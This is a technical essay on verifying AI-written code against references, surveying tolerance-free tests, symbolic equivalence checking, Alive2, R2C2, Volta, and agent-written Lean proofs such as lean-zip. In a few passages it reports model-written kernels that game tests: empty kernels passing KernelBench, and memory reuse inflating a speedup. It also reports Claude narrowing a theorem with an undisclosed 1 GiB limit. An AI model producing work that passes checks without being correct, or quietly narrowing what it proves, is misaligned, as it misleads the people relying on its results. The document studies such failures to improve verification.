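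The softmax kernel was one of 24 in the experiment, 15 correct and 9 faulty. Sarkar's tool chose sizes from sets such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, and compared each output with a double-precision calculation. It flagged all 9 faulty kernels and none of the correct ones. It also stored the inputs for every failure so anyone could replay it exactly, and shrank the softmax failure to one row of three numbers.

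Sarkar planted the faults himself, basing them on documented mistakes by language models. The experiment therefore shows which kinds of fault a test at one fixed size can miss, but not how often models make them. Some of the other faults are less convincing examples. One kernel doubled every output by leaving out a factor of 0.5, an error that a test at any size should catch unless its tolerance is extremely loose.

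### Checks that need no tolerance

Side-by-side comparisons of fractional outputs usually depend on a tolerance. People can disagree about whether the tolerance was too strict, but some checks avoid that disagreement.

If the program is supposed to be repeatable, the tester can run the candidate several times on the same input and require identical results. This can expose a race between parallel parts of the program, or a variable that still holds data from an earlier run.

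Running both versions can also show whether they produce invalid values in the same cases. Floating-point formats include a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as 0 ÷ 0. Most calculations that receive a NaN return a NaN, so a NaN in the output is a warning that something went wrong earlier. If the reference returns a NaN and the candidate returns 3.7, the candidate has removed that warning, and no numerical tolerance applies to the difference.

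The candidate should also run on inputs of every permitted size and return an output of the right shape. For example, a kernel that crashes on a list of 257 numbers has failed, even if it is accurate on a list of 256.

Finally, the tester can check known relations between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. Reordering the employees in a payroll file should not change anyone's pay. Doubling every number in one of two matrices should double every number in their product. In binary floating-point, this should hold exactly unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format, because doubling changes only the exponent. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any input to make these checks. However, a badly broken program can pass them. For example, a payroll system that pays everyone nothing would pass the reordering check. These checks therefore work best in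 addition to the comparison with the old version.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied checks of this kind to a public collection of model-written kernels, each meant to replace a specific PyTorch component. They started with 3,134 kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums. They kept those with a recorded speedup, the only sign in the collection that a kernel had passed the collection's own tests. They then dropped kernels that had no fractional inputs to vary or failed to compile. Of the remaining 2,638 kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed at least one check that involved no tolerance.

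| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returned an ordinary number where the original returned a NaN or infinity, or otherwise misplaced such a value | 868 |
| Gave different outputs in five runs on the same input | 126 |
| Failed to run at all | 62 |
| Returned memory that a later call would overwrite | 25 |
| Caused a GPU error during the checks | 16 |
| At least one of these | 1,043 |

An ordinary test can miss a bug that overwrites earlier results. One matrix multiplication kernel returned its result in the same piece of memory on every call, which saved time and helped give it a recorded speedup of about four times. A test that checks each result immediately will pass. But if a program computes A, then B, and then uses both, A will contain B's numbers.

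Most of the 39.5% comes from the check with invalid values, and without that check the figure is 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha scattered NaNs and infinities through the inputs, and acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support them. They count the failures anyway because each kernel was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a component that passed the invalid values on. Whether these failures should count depends on the domain D, the set of permitted inputs. A team that trains neural networks and relies on NaNs to detect a failing run should care about the 39.5%, while the 8.7% is more relevant to a team that screens out invalid values beforehand.

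The 8.7% still includes kernels whose results varied between runs, and parallel scheduling can cause harmless variation in the last digits. If users don't need repeatable results either, at most 103 of the 2,638 kernels (about 4%) failed in one of the three remaining ways.

These figures leave out most failures at new sizes. Shah and Shrestha found that 420 kernels, 18% of those they could test at other sizes, failed at a size other than the original. They didn't count kernels that ran but returned different numbers toward the 39.5%, because someone could still blame the tolerance for the difference. Adding only the kernels that would not run at a new size raises the figure to 41.1%. Across all the checks, including those with a tolerance, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one.

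For comparison, Shah and Shrestha ran the standard test from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for model-written kernels, which tries five random inputs at one fixed size. It accepted 93.7% of the kernels, including 958 that failed a tolerance-free check. The stricter checks did pass seven kernels that Shah and Shrestha had written and verified separately, although six of these had also been used to set the tolerances. They traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be plainly broken and 8 to be right or wrong depending on the tolerance. The other 7 were outside the scope of the checks.

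The rate may be quite different in other collections. In a second collection, from the company Sakana AI, 43 of the 213 kernels failed a check unrelated to numerical precision, usually because they didn't work at a new input size. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs at the original size.

### How large ports were checked

Several projects used agents in 2026 to translate large programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They used the old programs in different ways to check the new ones.

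The most direct comparison comes from Ladybird, an open-source web browser. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part converts a web page's JavaScript into bytecode, simple instructions that another part of the engine carries out. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical bytecode. He found no regressions in 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also browsed the web with both versions running at once, while the browser compared their output for every piece of JavaScript.

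This rule was stricter than users need, but it made the comparison simple, as in Maurice Heumann's game project, and also more sensitive. A wrong instruction in a branch a page rarely uses may not affect anything on the screen, but it changes the bytecode immediately. The drawback was that the Rust code had to imitate details of the C++ version, such as how it assigned values to registers. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the project is ready to retire the C++ version, and the bytecode may then legitimately change. By the end of February, Ladybird (2026) had made the Rust version the default on all platforms.

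People wrote the 65,359 tests to cover particular features of the language, so the tests aren't a random sample of the JavaScript on the web. They therefore don't support a bound of 3/65,359 on the chance of a difference. Kling's browsing is closer to a random sample, though it covers only the sites one developer visits.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust. About 64 instances of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On Linux, these tests made about 1.39 million checks. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner merged the new version after all the tests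 passed on six platforms. He doesn't describe running the two versions side by side.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the owner of Bun and maker of Claude, explains four of them. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently:

- The old code performed a necessary update inside an assertion, a line that checks a programmer's assumption. Zig ran the update in every build of the program. Rust removed it from the release build, the one that users get, so that automatic page reloading sometimes broke. A comparison would have had to use the release build to find this.
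- In a text format that uses two bytes for each unit, the old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of a file. The new version crashed. A fuzzer that varied the length of its files would probably have found this quickly.
- A placeholder number in the new code lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but few generators would produce a project that large. Somebody comparing the constants in the two versions would have had a better chance.
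- A change in how the program handled color codes made one command print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Comparing the exact text that both versions sent to the terminal would have revealed it, if the test included that command.

The team set up coverage-guided fuzzing only after the merge. It covered all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, and led to about 15 proposed fixes in 100 billion runs. Sumner doesn't say how many of the faults were already in the Zig version.

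Shared tests are a stable reference only if the port doesn't change them. Sumner, posting on Hacker News as Jarred, said that the merge changed 28 test files but removed no existing test or check. One of the changes was to a test of deeply nested data files. At 25,000 levels, the old version ran out of memory for nested calls and reported an error, as the test required. The Rust version used less of this memory and read the file, so the team raised the test to 200,000 levels. The edit is sensible, but it reflects a change in observable behavior, because some files that used to cause an error no longer do. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that the old one still has. A side-by-side comparison would report a difference for each bug that its inputs triggered, and someone would have to approve the difference.

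GitHub used a staged rewrite to move the software that runs its coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, as Toub (2026) describes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). A bridge between the two languages let new Rust components work with the remaining TypeScript ones, and the team checked the changes with automated tests and human review. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, says that each pull request replaced one component and that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the work. It also warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behavior. Replacing a program piece by piece makes such omissions easier to trace, though it doesn't prevent them. If users report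 a new fault after a release, the team can start with the few components it has replaced since the previous one.

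## When can a program prove that two versions are exactly equivalent?

Two versions that match on 2,000 test inputs may still differ on the next one. For code whose outputs should match exactly, such as a ledger, an access rule or a parser, a tool can sometimes prove that two versions match on every permitted input by expressing the question in formal logic. Automatic tools can do this for many pairs of small functions, and AI agents now write proofs for some larger ones.

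### Asking a solver for a difference

Suppose a Java function replaces negative numbers with zero. The reference version returns 0 if x is below 0 and x otherwise. An agent rewrites this as (x + |x|) ÷ 2 to avoid the branch.

Symbolic execution runs each version on the symbol x, which stands for any number. When a run reaches a condition, it splits into two paths and records what has to be true of x on each. For the reference, with r as the result, this gives:

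(x < 0 and r = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and r = x)

The absolute value in the candidate also depends on the sign of x, so its result c has two paths as well:

(x < 0 and c = (x − x) ÷ 2) or (x ≥ 0 and c = (x + x) ÷ 2)

The tool combines the two formulas, adds the condition r ≠ c, and passes the result to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds an x, anyone can run both versions on that counterexample. If it proves that no such x exists, the versions are equivalent. The solver may also run out of time before determining whether they are equivalent.

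With the integers of ordinary algebra, no such x exists. But Java's usual integers have 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to the negative end of the range. With these rules, the solver might return:

x = 1,073,741,824, r = 1,073,741,824, c = −1,073,741,824

Here x + |x| is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest possible value, so it wraps around to −2,147,483,648. Halving that gives the wrong answer. Every larger x fails too. A tester who tried only realistic ages or order sizes would never see the problem.

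Language models make mistakes of this sort. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a C function that packs four one-byte numbers into a single 32-bit number by shifting the second by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. C widens each byte before shifting it. The Rust translation shifted the numbers while they were still one byte wide, which left them unchanged, and then added them. Given 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returned 775,475,992 and the Rust function returned 337.

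The computation required for symbolic execution grows quickly. Thirty independent conditions in a row can produce about a billion paths, and a loop adds another path for each possible number of iterations, so tools often stop after a fixed number. Pointers complicate the analysis because a write through one may change data that the program reads through another. If the code calls an outside library, someone has to supply the library's code or a simplified stand-in.

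A check that compares return values can miss other differences in behavior. *RustAssure* (2025) used symbolic execution to compare C functions from five projects with Rust translations by a language model. The translations compiled for 89.8% of the functions, and 72% of those, or about 65% of all the functions, returned equivalent values. Hassnain points out that the check replaced calls through function pointers with stand-ins, so it couldn't observe what a function passed back to its caller through those calls. One of the translated functions reads comma-separated files and reports each field through such a call. With a certain setting, the C version distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks, but the Rust version doesn't. *RustAssure* recorded no verdict on this function.

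### One pair of functions at a time

Regression verification relies on the fact that a refactoring usually leaves most of a program unchanged. Suppose an agent tidies up a payroll function that calls a 2,000-line tax routine and subtracts the result from gross pay. The tool pairs the functions of the two versions and starts with those that the others call. Once it has proved that the tax routines agree, it replaces both with the same uninterpreted function, as an abstract that Microsoft published for a talk by Ofer Strichman describes. An uninterpreted function is a placeholder whose only known property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. The solver then has to compare only the few lines around the call.

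The same idea works for functions that call themselves. Suppose sum(n) returns 0 if n is 0 and n + sum(n − 1) otherwise, and the new version changes n + sum(n − 1) to sum(n − 1) + n. The tool assumes that the inner calls return the same value and checks that the outer calls then do as well, much like a proof by induction. Tools can check loops this way after rewriting them as functions that call themselves.

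Godlin and Strichman's *Regression verification* gives three reasons why proving two versions equivalent can be easier than proving a program correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits into smaller ones, and assuming that inner calls agree is enough for most practical loops and recursive functions. Strichman and Veitsman's *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (2016) adds that the effort depends on how much the two versions differ in meaning, not on their size.

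The assumption doesn't help if the inner calls receive different inputs. For example, a faster version of sum might add two numbers per call and continue with n − 2, while the original continues with n − 1. Placeholders can also produce false alarms. If the reference calculates |a − b| and the candidate calculates |b − a|, the results are always equal, but a tool that has replaced the absolute value function with a placeholder can't prove this without using the function's definition.

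These proofs usually establish only partial equivalence, which means that the two versions give the same output for the same input whenever both finish. A new version that hangs on every input meets this definition, so the checker also needs evidence that the new version stops when the old one does.

Programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time, don't fit the definition of equivalence. Their output may depend on which thread runs first, and Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) note that such a program would then not count as equivalent to itself. Checking one function at a time is also harder, because another thread may change shared data while the function is running.

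### Running two loops in step

A product program combines both versions into one program, with separate copies of their variables. An ordinary verification tool then checks that the two results are equal at the end. This is most useful for loops, because the combined program can run an iteration of one loop together with an iteration of the other.

Suppose the reference adds up 4 × i for every i from 0 to n − 1. The candidate avoids the multiplication by adding up a second number, j, which starts at 0 and grows by 4 each round. The proof needs a relational invariant, a statement about both versions that stays true from round to round. In this case, the invariant is that the two totals are equal and j = 4 × i.

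Before the first round, i, j and both totals are 0, so the invariant holds. If it holds before some round, both versions add the same amount, i grows by 1 and j grows by 4, so it still holds afterwards. Both loops stop after n rounds, so the final totals are equal. The proof covers every n and doesn't require working out that the total is 2n(n − 1).

A person or tool has to find the invariant and decide which rounds of the two loops correspond. That is hard if the agent has changed the algorithm. For example, the old version may look for duplicates in a list by comparing every pair of items, while the new one sorts the list and compares neighbours. The rounds of these loops don't correspond, so the proof has to show that sorting puts equal items next to each other and loses none.

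### Checking each run of a compiler

A compiler rewrites code every time it optimizes a program, so it faces the same problem as a refactoring agent on a larger scale. Proving the compiler correct would solve the problem, but this is hard for LLVM, which many programming languages use and which has about 2.6 million lines of code. Translation validation checks each result instead. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that uses a solver to compare a function before and after an optimization. The comparison doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the new version, and it wouldn't depend on how an agent produced one either.

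Alive2 checks for refinement, meaning that the candidate may do only what the reference was allowed to do. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give an example in which the reference divides x by y, and the candidate returns 8888 if y is 0 and otherwise divides as before. Dividing by zero is undefined behavior in LLVM's internal language, so the reference may do anything when y is 0, and returning 8888 is acceptable. The reverse change would fail because it would replace a defined result with undefined behavior. Without undefined behavior or random choices, refinement is the same as equivalence.

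Reordering additions can also introduce an overflow that makes the result undefined. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM had reordered the sum a + b + c + d as (a + c) + (b + d) so that it could do two additions at once. The numbers had 8 bits, so they could range from −128 to 127. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, adding from left to right gives 0, then 100, then 0. The reordered version begins with 100 + 100, which is out of range. The additions were marked as never overflowing, so the overflow made the result undefined. The developers fixed the optimization by removing the mark from the new code, so the sums wrap around and the total is 0 again.

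Running Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite led to reports of 47 new bugs, even though the tests were passing. Many of those tests checked only for a feature of the optimized code, such as whether it contained a certain instruction. On complete programs, though, the tool often reached no verdict:

| Program | Accepted | Rejected | Out of time or memory | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
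| gzip | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |
| Total | 5,364 | 84 | 5,934 | 12,840 |

Alive2 accepted about 22% of these pairs of functions, and more than half of all the pairs used a feature it didn't support. The most common unsupported features were function pointers and library functions for text, input and output. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of accepted pairs by less than 5%.

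Alive2 may accept a faulty pair because it follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations. Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported, and it found 29. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations of a loop, and one involved an infinite loop. The other five escaped because Alive2 treated certain local variables as unchanged by a function call, even if the called function could reach them through a pointer. Memory is hard to model, but Alive2 found 21 new bugs using the precise model of pointers and memory that Lee, Kim and colleagues describe in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*.

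The solver can be wrong too. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in their solver, Z3, that could make it give a wrong answer.

### Equivalent under which conditions?

The rewritten Java function, (x + |x|) ÷ 2, is equivalent to the original as long as x is below 1,073,741,824. This is conditional equivalence, which means that the versions agree on every input that meets a stated precondition. If x is a person's age, the proof is as useful as an unconditional one, but somebody has to check that every caller respects the limit. If a later change applies the function to file sizes, the function may fail even though neither version has changed and the proof is still valid.

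The fault may therefore be in the precondition. In the extreme case, contradictory conditions rule out all inputs, and the proof succeeds because there is nothing left to check. Hassnain found a similar problem in VERT, which translates C to Rust and uses a model checker, a tool that examines all possible runs up to some limit. In the released version, 21 faulty translations passed the check, which never reached the line that compared the two programs in any of them.

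One of these translations was supposed to calculate hexagonal numbers. The C version returns n(2n − 1) and the Rust version returns n², so for n = 3 they return 15 and 9. The check considered only 0 and 1 as inputs to its copy of the C code. The two formulas give the same results for both inputs, so this translation would have passed even if the comparison had worked.

A planted fault would expose either problem. Of the 34 AI-based C-to-Rust translators that Hassnain surveyed, only *Heimdall* (2026) had reported testing its check this way. Heimdall translates eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the core of an operating system. It accepts a translation only if a symbolic comparison finds it equivalent. Hassnain was able to re-test 11 of the other translators and found that their own checks, most of which relied on tests, had accepted 86 defective translations.

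A proof may also leave out part of the program's behavior. *Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* describes a tool that compares old and new versions of business software written in COBOL. It checks that both can go through the same sequence of conditions, jumps and database queries, but ignores all other statements. It marks sections it can't match as "unsure" for a person to review. Ignoring other statements was reasonable for the company in the study, which refactored code with 140 fixed rules, only 17 of which affected individual statements. An AI agent has no such fixed rules. If it accidentally changed a tax rate from 20% to 30%, this comparison would still find the versions equivalent.

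### Proofs written by agents

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can handle loops of any length and many other things that defeat automatic solvers, but people used to have to write most of the proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four demanding properties of a function in a decompression program, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. A small, separate part of the proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model or read the proof, though people still have to read the theorem to make sure it covers what they care about.

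*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) reports the best recent results on AI-made translations. Its tool, R2C2, was tested on language-model translations of 519 C programs into Rust. Agents proved 486 of the translations (94%) correct for runs of any length. R2C2 showed that three were wrong by giving a counterexample for each, and the other 30 remain undecided. Checking a translation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average.

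R2C2 first compiles both versions to LLVM's internal language, so that a single set of rules applies to both. The two versions may still store the same data differently. One program in the paper copies a list of numbers, sorts the copy and looks for equal neighbours. The C version stores the copy as a plain array, while the Rust version stores it in a structure that also records its length and capacity. The proof treats both as the same abstract list, and a written specification describes what each library function, such as sorting, does to that list, so the agent only has to prove the part specific to this program. For input and output, R2C2 compares the sequence of interactions with the outside world, including the replies, and requires that the C program could produce any sequence the Rust program can.

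The 94% isn't directly comparable to the 65% from *RustAssure*, which used an older model and functions from real projects. R2C2's programs came from a benchmark suite, and each had a single public function. Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on a small image-compression library that reads and writes files.

Agents can also prove that their own optimizations are safe. In *Provably safe EVM optimizations that compilers won't do*, Claude made three improvements to a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain and proved in Lean that each was equivalent to the original. One replaced a two-byte instruction with a one-byte instruction in nine places, shortening the program from 86 bytes to 77. Such changes are meant to lower the fee for running the program. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that agents have written verified versions of 100 GPU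 kernels, though rounding complicates what a proof about a kernel means.

The best-known example of optimizing code under a proof is lean-zip. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data at any compression level and decompressing the result returns the original data. The proof has 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer (2026).

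Agents then repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. The agents could keep a change only if the proof still worked or they could repair it. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that lean-zip eventually compressed a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program. Some other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

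This theorem proves that the new version has one property, not that it is equivalent to the old one. The new compressor may write different bytes, which gives the agents room to improve it. But a compressor that saved the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. So would one that used a format only its matching decompressor could read. Benchmarks and the existing tests have to catch such cases. To prove full equivalence, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends writing a slow, obviously correct program and proving that the fast one is equivalent to it. In February 2026, the lean-zip project was working on such a proof.

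The theorem also applies only to data smaller than 1 GiB, about a billion bytes. Compression doesn't require this limit. Claude added it to make the proof easier, and AI Engineer notes that it doesn't appear in the plain-language requirement. Someone who read only that requirement would expect the guarantee to cover a two-gigabyte video.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude tested lean-zip with fuzzers and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in 105 million runs. Claude did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program if it listed an enormous size for its contents. The crash was in the part that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

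The same kind of file exposed an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. For the largest possible n, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program could write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. Every proof about a Lean program assumes the runtime works correctly, so no proof about lean-zip could have ruled this out.

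A proof about machine code doesn't depend on the runtime. In July 2026, ImperialViolet could prove machine-level code equivalent to Lean functions only if the functions were tiny. By December, *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) described 1,053 lines of machine-level code that agents had written and optimized for FizzBuzz, a counting game that replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. A single theorem covers every byte the program prints, with up to 64 threads. The threads don't cause the problem that Chaki and colleagues describe, because the game has only one correct output and the program must produce it whichever thread runs first. Even in its slowest run, the program printed 334 GB per second, faster than the best human-written version on the same computer. The theorem still relies on a model of the processor and Linux, which the agents also built.

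## Can equivalence be proved when rounding makes the outputs differ?

Suppose an agent changes (a + b) + c to a + (b + c). The two expressions can't be proved identical in double precision because their results sometimes differ. In the earlier example with 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1, one order gave 1 and the other 0. But a tool can prove that they are equal over the real numbers, where nothing is rounded. A tool can also prove that the results differ by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ if a, b and c all lie between −1 and 1. A stricter tool might require identical floating-point results, reject this change, and accept only changes that keep the additions in order. Researchers have built tools of all three kinds, and one sometimes accepts a change that another rejects.

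### The same formula over the real numbers

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that compares two GPU kernels automatically. Its main example is softmax, the operation in Sarkar's faulty kernel. With four inputs, x₀ to x₃, and with exp(x) standing for e to the power of x, the first output should be:

exp(x₀) ÷ (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃))

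The plain version of the kernel uses four threads. Each thread computes one exponential, stores it in memory that all four share, and waits at a barrier until the others have done the same. It then adds the four stored numbers and divides its own exponential by the sum.

The online version, part of a fast method called FlashAttention, doesn't need the shared memory. Each thread goes through the whole list once, tracking the largest number so far and a running sum of exponentials. It subtracts that number from each input before taking the exponential, and rescales the sum whenever it finds a larger one.

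Volta uses symbolic execution to get a formula for each output of both versions. Let M₁ be the larger of x₀ and x₁, M₂ the largest of the first three inputs, and M₃ the largest of all four. The first output of the online version is exp(x₀ − M₃) ÷ S, where S is:

((exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁)) × exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) × exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃)

Volta must then check whether this output equals the plain one for all real inputs. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so M₁ and M₂ cancel. For example, the x₀ term becomes exp(x₀ − M₃). Every term in S is then the corresponding term of the plain sum multiplied by exp(−M₃). The numerator contains the same factor, so the factor cancels and leaves the plain formula.

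Volta does this by multiplying everything out, sorting the terms and comparing them. Driscoll and colleagues prove that this method always gives the right answer for sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. The proof doesn't cover maxima or exponentials inside exponentials, although Volta can handle the maxima in softmax. The general-purpose solver Z3 returned no answer for three FlashAttention kernels that Volta proved correct, even after the researchers gave Z3 the rule for multiplying exponentials.

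The formulas are unreliable if the threads interfere with each other, so Volta also checks for races. It runs each thread in turn up to the next barrier and records what the thread reads and writes in shared memory. If someone deletes the barrier from the plain softmax, thread 0 may read the exponential of x₁ before thread 1 has stored it, and Volta reports a race. Volta has to try only one order of the threads, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order reveals no race or deadlock, every other order produces the same formulas.

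That proof requires the number of threads, the size of every list, every memory address and the outcome of every branch to be known before the data arrives. Volta rejects kernels that don't meet these conditions. Many neural-network kernels meet them because programmers tune the kernels for fixed sizes. A kernel that sorts its inputs usually doesn't, because its next step depends on the last comparison. Each proof also applies only to the size checked, so a proof for four inputs doesn't cover five.

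A GPU divides a large task among blocks of threads. Volta also assumes that all the blocks in a kernel behave like the first, the only one it compares, and this could hide a fault. One kernel in the study, a convolution (a filter applied across an image), has 302,500 columns of output and handles 128 at a time, so the last group is only partly full. Volta would miss an error in how the kernel handles that group.

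Within those limits, Volta works well on code written by language models. After a model spent 13 rounds optimizing this convolution kernel, making it 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version, Volta proved it equivalent to a simple reference. It also verified three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code. Of seven kernels in an NVIDIA tutorial, it rejected three for races because they rely on groups of 32 threads advancing together, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Every comparison took less than three minutes.

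Other tools have agents write the proofs. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) verified memory and thread safety for 74% of the model-written kernels it was tried on, taking about three minutes per kernel, but established equivalence for only 14%. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) verified nine of ten kernels adapted from popular software for running and training language models. The proofs apply to the adapted kernels, and in nine of the ten the adaptation slightly changed what the code means, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. Some of the proofs also took a lot of computation, including one that required the model to process 529 million tokens (pieces of text).

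LARK rejected the tenth kernel because one thread reads a number while another may be overwriting it. The kernel then discards the number it read, so the race is harmless and no output test could detect it. Zhang and colleagues accept such false alarms so that the tool never approves a kernel with a harmful race. They also planted 42 faults in verified kernels, one at a time, and LARK rejected every faulty version.

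### Equal over the reals, but not equally accurate

Suppose all four inputs to softmax are 100, so each output should be one quarter. The plain version computes exp(100), which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. This exceeds the single-precision maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the result overflows to infinity. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns four NaNs. The online version first subtracts 100 from each input, so it computes exp(0) = 1 four times and returns one quarter for each output.

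Volta's proof that the plain and online versions are equivalent is still valid, because it treats values as real numbers, which don't overflow. An agent that replaces the plain version with the online one makes the code more robust. But if an agent simplifies the online version to the plain one, relying on the same proof would let through a change that breaks the program for large inputs.

A kernel can also lose accuracy without overflowing. Martínez and Sorensen tested a simple kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector, adding about a million products from left to right for each output. Its results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost in each addition and adds them back later, the largest difference fell to about 0.03, even though the two kernels compute the same thing over the real numbers.

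Their agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs. Kuiper makes this gap explicit with a relation, written ≈, between a floating-point number and the real number it is meant to represent. If f ≈ x and g ≈ y, then f + g ≈ x + y, however large the rounding error in computing f + g. Multiplication and the other basic operations work the same way. By these rules, even the 0 in the example at the start of this section counts as an approximation of the exact sum, 1.

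Most of the 100 kernels that Martínez and Sorensen's agents verified have only this kind of guarantee (86 according to the paper's text, 78 according to its appendix). The rest, such as a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, have proofs of exact floating-point equality.

A proof over the real numbers is still useful alongside a numerical test. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimization that drops clipping, a step that limits extreme values. The outputs may stay within the tolerance on the test inputs, but a proof attempt would fail because the two formulas differ. Once someone has proved that the formulas match, the test only has to check the effects of computer arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues divide the work this way. They state that LARK's theorems do not cover rounding, overflow or quantization (storing numbers in a coarser format), and they check those with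 a test on a GPU.

### Testing the bits and proving the formula

The fastest kernels use new hardware features, and formal models of those features often appear years later. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing how a kernel's threads interact and using proof only for what the kernel computes.

RESOLVE first runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input and compares all of its memory, bit for bit. In some runs it delays selected reads and writes. If two threads are racing for the same memory, a delay can change which one reaches it first, and so change the result. The tool works on the compiled program, so the kernel can be written in any language. It assumes that a correct kernel always gives the same result. That was reasonable for the 100 kernels in the main experiment, because only one used an operation that can legitimately add fractions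 in a varying order.

If the candidate passes but its output differs from the reference's, agents rewrite both kernels in a simpler form with as few interacting threads as possible. RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the original's bit for bit in every test. This check needs no tolerance because each rewrite should perform the same arithmetic in the same order as the original. The agents then translate the simpler versions into Kuiper, again with a bit-for-bit check. They write a specification from the reference alone and prove that both translations satisfy it over the reals.

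Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tried this on kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized for KernelBench tasks. All the kernels had passed the benchmark's tolerance tests.

| Outcome | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Matched the reference bit for bit in every test | 15 |
| Contained no computation at all | 2 |
| Proved equal to the reference over the reals | 11 |
| Undecided because Kuiper lacked an instruction | 2 |
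| Undecided because the kernel used an approximate formula | 1 |
| Total | 31 |

Early tests settled 17 of the 100 kernels, and the researchers took only 14 of the other 83 through the whole process. The proof step succeeded for 11 of those 14 and took a median of nearly two hours per kernel.

The two empty kernels were supposed to compute simple functions of each input. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues don't explain how the kernels passed the benchmark's tests. Martínez and Sorensen describe one possibility: an empty kernel can appear correct if the computer gives it memory that still contains the reference's answer.

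The kernel with the approximate formula replaced the exponential with the first few terms of an infinite series. Such a formula can be accurate enough for any practical purpose, but it can't be proved equal to the exponential because the two are different functions over the reals. The softmax problem is the reverse, since a kernel can be proved equivalent over the reals and still return NaNs.

A successful result also depends on tests, because the proof covers only the two Kuiper programs, and only tests check that these programs match the kernels people will run. If the optimized kernel misbehaves on a rare input that no test includes, the agents' simpler version may leave out the fault, and the proof will still succeed.

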